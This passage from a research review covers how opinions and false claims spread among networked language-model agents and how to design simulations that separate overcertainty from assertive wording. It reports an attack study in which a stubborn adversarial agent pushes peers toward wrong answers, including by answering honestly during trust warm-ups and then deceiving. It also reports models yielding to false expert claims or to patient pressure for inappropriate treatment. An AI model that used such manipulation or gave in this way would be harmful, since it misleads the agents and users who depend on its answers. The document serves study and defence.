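| Weight the others give it (*h*) | Influence if *s* = 0.3 | Influence if *s* = 0.9 | Influence if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Being heeded and being hard to move therefore add to an agent's influence separately, and their effects multiply. Raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the odds, raising *s* from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies them by seven, and doing both multiplies them by 21. Overassertive wording would presumably raise *h*, if agents favour firm statements, while overcertainty would raise *s*. An agent that hedges everything it writes could still dominate a group by keeping its view while the others change theirs, so an experiment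 that varied only wording might miss overcertainty, the more powerful of the two faults.

A simulation might also miss the effect by stopping too early. If a stubborn agent starts at 1, all the others start at 0, and *h* is 0.3, the others' average belief is 0.30 after one round, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten. If *h* is 0.1, the average is only 0.65 after ten rounds.

The stubborn agent wins completely only because everyone else eventually forgets where they started. In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model that adds an anchor. In each round, an agent gives some weight *g* to its original opinion, and divides the rest as in DeGroot's model. When *h* is 0.3, a stubborn agent's share of the others' average final belief is then

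$$\frac{0.3(1-g)}{0.3+0.7g}$$

This is 100% if the others have no anchor, 73% if *g* is 0.1, and 41% if *g* is 0.3. If everyone is a little stubborn, one very stubborn agent can do less harm, but the group may never fully agree, even when it should.

### Whether AI agents follow these models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies Friedkin and Johnsen's model to deliberate attacks on groups of AI agents. In a press release on the research, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (idw, 2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network where one company configures its agent to steer the group's decision.

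They derived how much a stubborn attacker's position in the network should matter. Suppose each ordinary agent's final opinion gives equal weight to its own starting opinion and to the average opinion of its peers. In a group of six, their formulas then give the attacker's opinion a 58% weight in the group's average final opinion if the attacker is at the centre of a star, where everyone else hears only from it. The weight is 31% if all the agents hear from one another, and 23% if the attacker is at the edge of the star. As the group grows, the weight stays at about half for an attacker at the centre but shrinks towards zero in the other two cases.

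They then tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool to use. They instructed one agent in each group, the attacker, to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut its peers. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds and reported a probability for every answer in each round. On questions that the ordinary agents got right without an attacker, an attacker at the centre turned 65% of these agents from the right answer to a wrong one. The figure was 33% when everyone heard from everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. This order matches the theory. The percentages are also close to the theoretical shares, but that means little because they measure different quantities.

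The equations also matched how beliefs changed during the discussions, even though the agents only talked to each other and never saw the equations. Fitted to beliefs up to round 7, the equations predicted 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10, depending on the model and the task.

This is good evidence that a single agent that won't change its answer can mislead a group of AI agents, but it is weaker evidence about overconfidence. The attacker was told to argue for an answer, which is different from being too sure of one, and its prompt affected its persistence, persuasiveness and arguments all at once. Making the ordinary agents more persuasive, which the researchers equate with assertiveness, generally made attacks less successful. Assertiveness may therefore help whichever side has it, including agents that defend a correct answer.

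Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence that changes how agents weigh messages rather than how they word them. The operator scores the agents on ten warm-up questions, attaches a trust score to each agent's messages, and tells the others to give more weight to trusted agents. In the formula above, this lowers *h* for unreliable agents. With the model Qwen3-235B, the defence cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%. However, an attacker that answered correctly during the warm-up gained the others' trust and then succeeded 61% of the time. Continuing to check agents on a random fifth of the questions reduced this to 8%.

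Uneven influence can help a group. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), which also uses Friedkin and Johnsen's model, finds that agents' influence changes with the question. A group can do better than a single agent if the agents with the most influence on a question are also the most competent to answer it. Well-calibrated confidence could help bring this about, while overconfidence would give influence to less competent agents.

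Other experiments raise doubts about the averaging models' more basic prediction of where a group ends up. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, ran 80-round discussions among 20 agents on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. All the agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the main experiments, the researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to give their own opinion a weight of 80% and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%.

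The agents usually came to agree, and disagreement shrank about as fast as DeGroot's model predicts for each network. But the model couldn't predict what they would agree on. It was right 32% of the time about whether agents would end up for, against or neutral, compared with 33% for random guessing. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side. In a fully connected group, DeGroot's model gives a self-confident agent twice the long-run influence of an open-minded one. Yazici and colleagues didn't test this difference separately, but forecasts that took it into account did no better than chance.

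Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this pull towards a particular opinion. They assigned starting opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control to groups of 30 agents, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then fitted equations with and without a term that draws the agents towards one shared opinion. Including the term reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%, although it didn't help in one of the nine combinations of model and topic. In the fitted equations, the agents' attachment to their starting opinions had a weight of at most 0.04.

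The weights that Probine and colleagues fitted suggest that an agent whose only neighbour never changed its mind would end up between 1% and 49% of the way to that neighbour's opinion, depending on the model and the topic. The shared opinion would account for most of the rest. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment had no such neighbour. The researchers also caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts and their way of scoring opinions.

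These results may be compatible with Abedini's, although they seem to contradict the finding that starting opinions mattered. Abedini's ordinary agents started with whatever answer their model gave when it worked alone, so holding on to a starting opinion would look the same as returning to the model's usual answer. Probine's team separated the two effects by assigning the starting opinions, and the agents moved towards a view that seems to come from the model. If this explanation is right, the spread of a false claim depends heavily on how inclined the underlying model is to accept it. Agents would steadily resist a loud agent's claim if their model rejects it, but a claim that the model is already partly inclined to accept might spread without a loud agent.

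Unlike these three experiments, a second study from EPFL gave the agents fresh evidence as they talked. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had groups of 12 and 23 agents work out which of three films a series of descriptive tags came from. In every round, each agent received a new tag and updated its probabilities for the three films, then revised them again after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. Beliefs in both groups settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*, even though the larger group sometimes received tags from the wrong one.

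The agents' beliefs closely followed a rule known as *non-Bayesian social learning*. Each agent first updates on its own evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It then takes a geometric average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them:

$$\mu_k(\theta) \propto \prod_{\ell} \psi_\ell(\theta)^{a_{\ell k}}$$

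Here $\psi_\ell(\theta)$ is the probability that agent $\ell$ gives to answer $\theta$ after seeing its own evidence, and $a_{\ell k}$ is the weight that agent $k$ gives to agent $\ell$.

Overcertainty does more damage under geometric averaging than under ordinary averaging. Suppose two equally weighted agents give a claim probabilities of 20% and 80%. Both averages are 50%. If the second agent overstates its 80% as 99%, the ordinary average rises to about 60%, but the geometric average rises to 83%. New evidence can still correct the error over time, unless an agent gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. Its neighbours' averages then become zero too, and later evidence cannot raise them. In theory, an agent that rounds its 99% confidence in a false claim up to 100% could stop a whole network from learning the truth.

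Firsova and colleagues didn't test this, because all their agents started with equal probabilities for the three films. The agents also exchanged only numbers, so assertive wording couldn't influence them.

### Chains of persuasion

Averaging models describe gradual shifts in opinion, but Ghafouri and colleagues' conjecture concerns runaway cascades, in which claims pass from one agent to the next. The simplest model of this spread is a *branching process*. Each agent that adopts a claim passes it to a fixed number of new peers, who each adopt it with the same probability.

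Suppose that every adopter reaches four peers, and each of them adopts the claim with probability 0.2. An adopter then produces an average of 0.8 new adopters, so the chain always dies out in the end. It reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. If firmer wording raises the probability to 0.3, the average number of new adopters becomes 1.2, and the chain can keep growing. To find how often it does, let *q* be the probability that a chain dies out. For this to happen, each of the four peers must either decline the claim or start a chain that itself dies out:

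$$q = (0.7 + 0.3q)^4$$

The smallest solution is about 0.6, so about 60% of chains still fail, often because the first few peers all decline. The other 40% or so grow until they run short of new agents. In a large network, changing how individual readers respond by ten percentage points therefore turns an average reach of five agents into about a 40% chance of reaching a large part of the network.

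The same change matters much less if the claim is already spreading easily. Raising the adoption probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of a runaway cascade only from 91% to 97%. An experimenter therefore has to know how close the claim is to the threshold. These calculations assume that a single contact can be enough to make an agent adopt the claim and that no two adopters reach the same peer. They don't hold for complex contagion, in which an agent needs endorsements from several peers before adopting it.

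Overconfidence can also push a claim over the threshold by making agents repeat it. If an adopter tells each of its four peers twice, and each message has a 20% chance of success, the chance of persuading a given peer rises to 36%. Each adopter then persuades an average of 1.44 peers. This assumes that the second message is as persuasive as the first, which may overstate the effect of repetition.

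A single overassertive agent makes little difference in this model. If the agent that starts the chain is firm and all later adopters hedge, the average reach rises from five agents to seven. Chains can keep growing only if more than half of adopters are firm. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, one agent that never changes its mind can win over everyone. A simulation with one overconfident agent therefore tests a different prediction from a simulation where all the agents are overconfident, and a negative result in one would not rule out an effect in the other.

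In the branching model, overassertiveness would favour false claims in particular when the adoption rates for firmly worded and hedged claims fall on either side of the threshold. Suppose that agents adopt firmly worded claims with probability 0.3 and hedged ones with probability 0.2. Well-calibrated agents hedge only the doubtful claims, so those die out while well-supported claims can keep spreading. If the agents word everything firmly, both kinds can spread. This is the most favourable case for the hypothesis. If both rates were below the threshold, neither kind of claim would spread far however the agents worded it. If both were above it, hedging would slow false claims but not reliably stop them.

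## How a simulation can vary certainty and assertiveness separately

Firm wording could push a false claim over the threshold at which it keeps spreading. Whether it does depends on how often agents adopt firm and hedged claims, which can't be worked out from mathematics alone. A simulation can measure those rates if it changes certainty and assertiveness one at a time and keeps everything else the same.

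### The basic loop

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* describes its procedure in enough detail to serve as a template. With a single persuader, a run goes like this:

1. The researchers choose a graph. They take the follower links of a small Twitter network, discard the users and their tweets, and put one agent at each node.
2. They give each agent a starting belief between 0.1 and 0.9, which is higher the closer the agent is to the persuader. A persona puts the number into words, such as "somewhat agree".
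3. They seed a claim. The most-followed agent, the persuader, posts a statement such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections" and argues for it throughout.
4. The program shows each agent a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies. Posts from accounts the agent follows always qualify, and other posts qualify with a probability of 30%.
5. Each agent explains what it plans to do and then acts. It can post, comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow or do nothing.
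6. The program probes the belief of every agent except the persuader.
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat for ten rounds, while a log records which agent saw which post and how it got there.

Starting beliefs in this design depend on network position, so their effects are hard to separate. In the densest network, nearly every agent already agreed with the lone persuader at the start. This left less room to move towards the persuader, which may partly explain why fewer agents did so than in sparser networks. Assigning starting beliefs at random would avoid this problem.

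Probine and colleagues set agents' starting beliefs with sentences ranging from "completely opposed" to "strongly believes". Telling an agent that it strongly believes something gives it a position, but may also make it write more firmly. A test of assertiveness should therefore assign every position in equally plain language.

### What agents see and when they respond

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), as in the experiment by Savcisens and colleagues, agents learn how their neighbours' opinions are split but not what the neighbours write. This makes it easy to measure how many endorsements it takes to sway an agent, but there is no wording to vary.

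Free-text messages can vary in wording, but they also differ in other ways. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment using the small model Qwen3-4B, in which one agent in each pair was right and the other was wrong. The receiving agent saw either its partner's answer alone or its partner's full reasoning. With full reasoning, agents that had been wrong corrected themselves more often, by 12 to 42 percentage points depending on the questions, but agents that had been right kept their answer less often, by 16 to 38 points. The full messages were also longer, so length may explain part of the effect. A test of assertiveness needs messages of equal length and the same number of endorsers in each condition.

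The same model can produce different outcomes depending on whether agents respond all at once or one after another, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). For example, if two agents disagree and each copies the other, they swap opinions forever when they update together but agree after one step when they take turns. But updating together tends to make opinions settle faster, according to *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026).

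In the template, all the ordinary agents respond at the same time to the same fixed set of posts. This shows which posts came before each change of belief, but a claim can travel only one link per round, so no chain can be longer than ten links. If agents take turns, a claim might cross the whole network in one round or hardly move, depending on the order, so the order should be random.

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) paired agents at random instead of running in rounds. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two of the ten agents. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and gave its reaction.

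Memory mainly affects whether a belief lasts. An agent without memory may drop a claim only because the post has left its feed. Chuang and colleagues compared agents that kept a record of every exchange with agents that kept a running summary. The average final opinion of false claims was similar, at −1.33 with full records and −1.37 with summaries on a scale from −2 to 2. Full records are still safer for testing assertiveness, because a summary may omit a message's hedges.

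Ye and colleagues found that agents interacted more with like-minded agents when the feed grew from five posts to ten, but changing how far back agents could remember had no significant effect. They had fixed the agents' opinions, however, so the result is little evidence of how memory affects beliefs.

### Reading an agent's belief

The probe in the template is a multiple-choice question with seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The program reads the probability that the model gives to each answer's letter and computes a weighted average:

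$$b = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=0}^{6} k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer *k*, counting from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 6 for "strongly agree". An agent that gives all its probability to "neutral" scores 0.5, the same as an agent split evenly between the two extremes. The average therefore measures position but not certainty. For a factual claim, a separate true-or-false question would measure certainty more directly.

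Token probabilities don't always match what a model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the most likely first token disagreed with the written answer in more than 60% of cases at worst. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B, a small Google model, scored 30% on a knowledge test when judged by first tokens and 51% when judged by its text. A Mistral model of similar size scored almost the same both ways. These models are old, but the variation between them is a reason to check any new model before relying on its token probabilities.

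Researchers can instead ask agents to state their views. Chuang and colleagues had agents react in their own words and used a second model to turn each reaction into a score. This works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. But if an instruction makes an agent write more firmly, its stated opinion will sound firmer too, and the probe may register a change in certainty when only the wording has changed. Using both kinds of probe would help reveal this error.

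Answering a belief probe could also influence an agent that remembers the question. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) avoids this by keeping the probes out of the agents' conversation history and memory.

Finally, the experimenter must decide what counts as adoption. In the template, an agent is on the persuader's side at 0.60 or above, and "converted" if it ends there after rising by at least 0.10. An agent that rises from 0.65 to 0.80 is therefore labeled converted, even though it started on the persuader's side. To measure cascades, the experimenter should count only agents that start below 0.60 as adopters. Requiring them to stay above that threshold for two probes in a row would exclude agents that only fluctuate around it.

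### Changing the wording but not the content

An experimenter can vary assertiveness by rewriting messages, as Ghafouri and colleagues did for their survey. They told GPT-4o to keep the length about the same and include all the evidence. But they also told it to make the softer version sound like someone discussing an unfamiliar topic and the firmer one like a chief executive. Readers might respond to apparent ignorance or authority rather than to hedging. A cleaner instruction would be to change only the words that express doubt or confidence.

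Their survey showed that people noticed the change in tone, but it didn't test whether the evidence was still there. This is worth checking because models can drop content when they edit. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a model editing an essay on self-driving cars removed its mention of their drawbacks. Models can also change the tone when they paraphrase neutrally. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 75% of model outputs that should have preserved meaning noticeably changed how certain a text sounded. When rewriting, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

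*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, shows how to check whether a rewrite changes tone without changing content. The researchers rewrote scientific papers to sound more or less confident. They counted hedges and boosters (words that add emphasis, such as "clearly") to confirm that the tone had changed, and measured agreement in content with an automatic score called AlignScore. The low-confidence versions scored 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the score to 0.935, so part of the apparent loss of content came from the change in tone.

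The average score can be high even when one important fact is lost. For short posts, a person or a second model could list every factual statement in the original and check that the firm and soft versions contain those statements and no others. Researchers could also add a fixed hedge to otherwise identical messages, as Fein's team did when testing reward models. This keeps the evidence the same but tests only one way of hedging.

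Changing a message's certainty also changes its content, because "may treat dry cough" is a weaker statement than "treats dry cough". But the claim under discussion and the evidence for it can stay the same.

The program should rewrite every message on its way from writer to reader, not just the first, in both the firm and the hedged conditions. Agents restate claims in their own words, and if they tend to drop hedges, a cautious claim could sound firm after a few retellings. The writer's memory should keep the original message, because an agent that rereads the firm version might become more certain, and then certainty and assertiveness would no longer vary separately.

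### Changing certainty but not the wording

An experimenter can vary certainty by giving agents different private evidence. An agent with five reports that support a claim will probably be surer of it than an agent with one. It will also have more to quote, so the experimenter has to limit what both may cite. If the five reports are sound, the agent has good reason to be sure. To make it overcertain, the experimenter must give it evidence that looks stronger than it is, such as five reports that all repeat the same study.

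*Fine-tuning*, or further training on chosen examples, can change certainty without adding evidence. Leng's team, for example, changed models' stated confidence by changing the reward model. Accuracy changed too, so an experimenter would have to test a fine-tuned model's accuracy and wording as well as its certainty.

The easiest method is to choose models that already differ in certainty, but models also differ in knowledge, writing style and, as Ye and colleagues found, sensitivity to prompt layout.

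Telling an agent to be confident is easy, but it can change both certainty and assertiveness at once. The agent may become harder to persuade and write more firmly. If more of its neighbours then adopt its claim, researchers can't tell which change caused it.

Whichever method experimenters use, they should test it before the agents interact. They can probe each agent's certainty, score the assertiveness of its messages, and confirm that changing one doesn't change the other. They can also show every agent the same counterargument and record how much its belief changes. In the averaging models, certainty matters because it makes an agent harder to persuade. A higher probability on a probe would therefore mean little if the agent were still just as easy to persuade.

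Which agents are overcertain also matters. Private evidence can make the agent that starts a claim surer of it, but it can't control how sure later adopters will be. Fine-tuning can make every agent overcertain, but agents that are too sure of what they already believe may resist a new claim. Overcertainty could therefore make cascades rarer but harder to reverse.

### The full test

A complete test varies certainty, assertiveness, the truth of the claim and the network. With two levels of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. The two networks should have the same number of agents and links and differ in one property, such as clustering. If agents are right about 60% of the time on claims like those in the test, certainty and assertiveness combine as follows:

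| Certainty | Every message becomes | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | hedged | neither |
| 60% | firm | overassertive |
| 95% | hedged | overcertain, but sounds doubtful |
| 95% | firm | overcertain, and sounds it |

The test also needs a control group of agents that have no contact with each other, because agents can change their answers on their own. When Chuang and colleagues repeatedly asked isolated agents for their opinions, the answers tended to drift towards the truth.

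Zheng and colleagues show that the isolated agents should also keep writing. They gave eight copies of a model private briefs about a budget, had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds, and measured how far their answers shifted on an unrelated personality questionnaire. Summed over five traits, the talking copies shifted about 0.9 points more than idle copies with the same briefs. Copies that wrote privately for just as long shifted about 0.7 points more than the idle ones, and the difference between the talking and writing copies was not statistically significant. An experimenter who compared talking agents only with idle ones could mistake the effects of writing for the effects of peers.

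True claims are the other essential control. Suppose that a claim spreads through networks of 50 agents and wins over these numbers on average:

| Wording | Adopters of a true claim | Adopters of a false claim | False share of adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Firm | 30 | 15 | 33% |

A simulation with only false claims would show 50% more misinformation under firm wording. But firm wording increases the spread of true claims by the same proportion, so it doesn't favour false ones. It would favour them if the firm false claim reached 25 agents, for example, because the false share would then rise to 45%.

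Calibration could still help in the first case. If agents stated the true claim firmly and hedged the false one, they would produce 30 true adoptions and 10 false ones, so 25% of adoptions would be false. If they became overassertive and stated both firmly, that share would rise to 33%. Comparing these two conditions is closer to what Ghafouri and colleagues conjecture than simply comparing firm and hedged wording. The calculation assumes that the claims don't compete for attention, so some runs should put both in the same feed.

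The true and false claims should be as alike as possible. One way is to pair a claim with its opposite, as Chuang and colleagues did on 15 topics, including global warming. Even then, agents rejected false versions more strongly (−1.33) than they accepted true ones (0.52), so each version needs its own baseline, measured before contact. The match shouldn't be perfect, however, because truth can't affect what agents adopt if they have no knowledge or evidence that favours the true claim. Some agents should therefore receive evidence that supports it.

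### Outcomes and the number of runs

Four measures cover the conjecture:

- *Cascade size* is the number of agents that adopt the claim, apart from the one that started it, minus the number expected from the no-contact control.
- *Speed* is the number of rounds until half of the eventual adopters have adopted it.
- *False share* is the proportion of all adoptions that are of false claims, when equal numbers of true and false claims start out.
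- *Persistence* is the proportion of adopters that still accept the claim several rounds after its source stops posting, or after a correction.

Overcertainty would probably show most clearly in persistence. Average cascade size isn't enough to identify a runaway cascade. An average of 20 adopters could mean about 20 in every run, which doesn't look like a runaway cascade, or nearly all 50 agents in 40% of runs and none in the rest, which does.

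Agents in the same run influence one another, so they don't count as independent observations. Suppose an experimenter runs one network with firm wording, where 45 of 50 agents adopt the claim, and one with hedged wording, where 2 do. This difference could easily be due to chance, because 60% of chains in the earlier branching example died out even when the claim was above the threshold. Counting each agent separately would wrongly make the difference look overwhelming.

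Statisticians measure the problem with the *design effect*. For *k* agents per run whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ within the run, it is

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

The highest correlation Zheng and colleagues found was 0.129. At that correlation, the design effect for eight agents is about 1.9, so they provide as much information as about four independent agents. For 50 agents, the design effect is 7.3, so they provide as much information as about seven independent agents. The correlation is probably much higher in a cascade, where one adoption causes the next. The run should therefore be the unit of analysis, with each run supplying one cascade size, one speed and so on.

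Three runs in each of two conditions are too few to be conclusive. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 0.10. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, as did *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a study of a simulated technology forum. By a standard calculation, 30 runs per condition give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in runaway cascades from 30% to 65%. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 runs per condition.

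The factorial design makes better use of each run. Running each of the 16 conditions 30 times gives 480 runs, half with firm wording and half with hedged wording. But testing whether firmness helps false claims more than true ones requires comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many runs as measuring the overall effect of firmness with the same precision.

If each of 50 agents needs three model calls per round, for planning, acting and the probe, 480 runs of ten rounds take 720,000 calls, and rewriting the messages would add more. Ye and colleagues also recommend varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona, and testing several models before making claims about AI agents in general.

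### Platforms that could run parts of it

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulation of a social network. Agents follow one another, remember past interactions, and can like, share, comment on or flag posts. True and false news appear in the same feeds, and users can choose the underlying model, including open models that could give token probabilities. The platform therefore provides the network, the feed and the true-claim control. But it tracks engagement rather than belief, so an experimenter would have to add a belief probe, as well as a way to rewrite messages. In the published experiments, only about 10% of posts were false and new agents joined during the runs. An experimenter would need to change both settings to measure the false share and cascade size properly.

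SocCogEval, the public code from Zheng and colleagues, is strongest on controls. It starts with identical agents, gives them private briefs, and can turn off interaction or replace it with solitary writing. The evidence in each brief could set that agent's certainty. But the standard setup has only eight agents, which discuss budgets in pairs, so studying the spread of false beliefs would require seeded claims and a larger network.

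*SocioVerse2* (2026), another simulation platform, can run the same task with language models and with agents that follow fixed rules, so researchers can check whether a simulation reproduces known dynamics before adding overconfidence. It can also combine a core of language-model agents with many rule-based ones in a Twitter-like network. That should reduce the computation needed for larger networks, although agents that follow simple numerical rules wouldn't respond to how firmly a message is worded.

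## Experiments on a single agent that hears a confident peer

The second link in the hypothesis is that agents give more weight to firm statements than to hedged ones. An experimenter can test this without a network by asking an agent a question, showing it one message, and asking again. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025. In most of them, however, the firm message also differs from the alternative in its source, argument or truth, so tone is only one possible cause of the result.

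### The listener's own certainty

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, ran one of the simplest of these experiments, mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model answered a multiple-choice question, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then told it that another agent had picked one of the options, and it answered again. The questions came from six collections, three factual and three about opinions or social situations.

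The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer picked the option the model had ranked second, 33% when the peer's option was sampled from the model's probabilities, and 29% when the peer picked the option the model had ranked least likely. Four other OpenAI models showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1, for example, changed 45% of its answers when the peer picked its second choice and 29% when the peer picked its last.

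The model changed its answer most often when it gave its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model got 93% right alone and changed only 9% of its answers when a peer gave the model's second choice. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it got 45% right alone and changed 51% of its answers in response to the same kind of peer.

Cho and colleagues conclude that agents follow peers they perceive as confident. But their measure of "perceived confidence" is the probability that the listener itself gave to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The peer never sounded more or less sure. A listener that treats every endorsement as a small piece of evidence would behave in much the same way. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability of $p_1$ and the peer's answer $p_2$, and thinks the peer is *k* times as likely to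 pick that answer if it is right as if the listener's own answer is right. By Bayes' rule, it should switch when

$$k\,p_2 > p_1$$

If the two probabilities are 50% and 40%, the listener should switch whenever *k* is above 1.25. If they are 90% and 5%, *k* has to be above 18. The experiment therefore shows that a claim spreads more easily to agents that already half believe it, but it does not measure the effect of tone.

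It offers some support for the idea that overconfident agents are hard to persuade, but only by comparing questions the model was sure about with questions it wasn't. The researchers didn't vary the model's certainty on the same question. Telling agents "Please be stubborn" had almost no effect. On MMLU-Pro, agents changed 55% of their answers whether the researchers told them to be stubborn, told them to be agreeable or gave neither instruction.

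People tend to hold an attitude more firmly after stating it repeatedly, so *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models become harder to persuade when they must give a confidence score with each answer. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, they became easier to persuade. Asking a listening agent to score its confidence may therefore make it more likely to adopt a peer's claim.

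### Stated confidence

A peer can also state its confidence as a number. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size, debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, explained its reasoning and stated its confidence, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, each could defend or change its answer, for up to four turns in total.

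Both models conceded more often to a more confident opponent. Vamosi and Forkert say they can't tell whether the models responded to the confidence number or whether confident critiques were also better arguments. Question difficulty could matter too, since an opponent is probably more confident and more often right when an error is easy to spot. Changing the number while keeping the critique the same would separate these explanations.

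The debates also show that confident errors can be corrected. In 577 cases, about 6% of all the questions, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and changed it after hearing from its opponent. Overall accuracy rose from 84% to 89% for Qwen3 and from 78% to 87% for DeepSeek-R1.

This is weaker evidence about overcertain agents than it seems. The researchers had told the first model to be more self-confident, and neither model reported confidence below 60%. The models were also generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A stated 90% therefore didn't indicate that a model would be unusually hard to persuade. The 577 cases are also a count rather than a rate. More than a tenth of final answers were still wrong, and some of these may have been confident errors that the debate didn't correct.

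### Forceful wording and claims of authority

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had two agents give different answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. One agent neutrally explained the correct answer. The other argued for a false answer in emotional language, with instructions to show no doubt. A third agent, running on the same model, read both and chose one. The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

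They introduced a measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR), that counts confident mistakes more heavily. If $o_i$ is 1 when the judge picks the false answer to question *i* and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the judge's confidence, then

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i o_i\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose a judge answers ten questions, getting two wrong with 90% confidence and eight right with 50% confidence. Its error rate is 20%, but its CW-POR is 1.8 / 5.8, or 31%.

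Judges in the experiment chose false answers that were argued forcefully, and they were often highly confident in their choice. The experiment doesn't show how much the forceful tone contributed, because the false answer was always the one argued forcefully and the researchers varied only the length of the arguments. TruthfulQA's false answers are meant to be tempting, so judges might have chosen the same ones if an agent had explained them neutrally. Testing this would require false answers argued neutrally and true answers argued forcefully.

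Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a self-described expert. On medical questions, for example, a user might add, "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." GPT-4's accuracy collapsed from 72.1% to 18.3%, but GPT-4.1's barely changed:

| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Accuracy with the claim | Final answers that matched the claim | Answers that changed to match it |
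|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 18.3% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 70.5% | 16.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 83.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The fourth column is the "follow rate" that Celebi and colleagues report. It overstates the claim's influence on the better models because it includes questions on which a model had already chosen the same wrong option without the claim. GPT-4.1's final answer matched the claim 133 times, but 83 of these were mistakes it had also made without the claim. The last column, calculated from the paper's breakdown of the answers, excludes such cases.

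The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance, and they show that a firm false claim doesn't always have much effect, at least on multiple-choice questions. But the added sentence combines a claim with an expert's credentials and an expression of confidence, and the experiment didn't test the claim alone. GPT-4 might have followed "I think it's B" almost as often.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar pressure on models playing doctors. A model playing a patient asked for a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against, and repeated the request over ten exchanges using one of five tactics. The test covered 19 doctor models and 1,425 conversations. The doctor gave in 39.3% of the time when the patient cited supposed research. When the patient confidently presented the treatment as standard or already decided, the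 rate was 35.1%, the lowest of the five. None of the differences between tactics was statistically significant.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in, whereas Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. This counts against the idea that confident assertion has a special power over models, but each tactic appeared in only 285 conversations, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. All five patients also kept pressing after the doctor said no. Peng and colleagues included no patient who asked once, tentatively, and then accepted the doctor's advice, so their experiment compares kinds of pressure but doesn't test whether firm wording works better than hedging.

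### Who the message comes from

Researchers can also keep an answer the same and change only who supposedly gave it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. Each type of group was right half the time, so the label carried no information about accuracy.

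On questions about short passages, the models were wrong about 11% of the time when they answered alone. They agreed with a wrong answer 16% of the time when nine other language models had supposedly all given it, and 37% of the time when nine experts supposedly had. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

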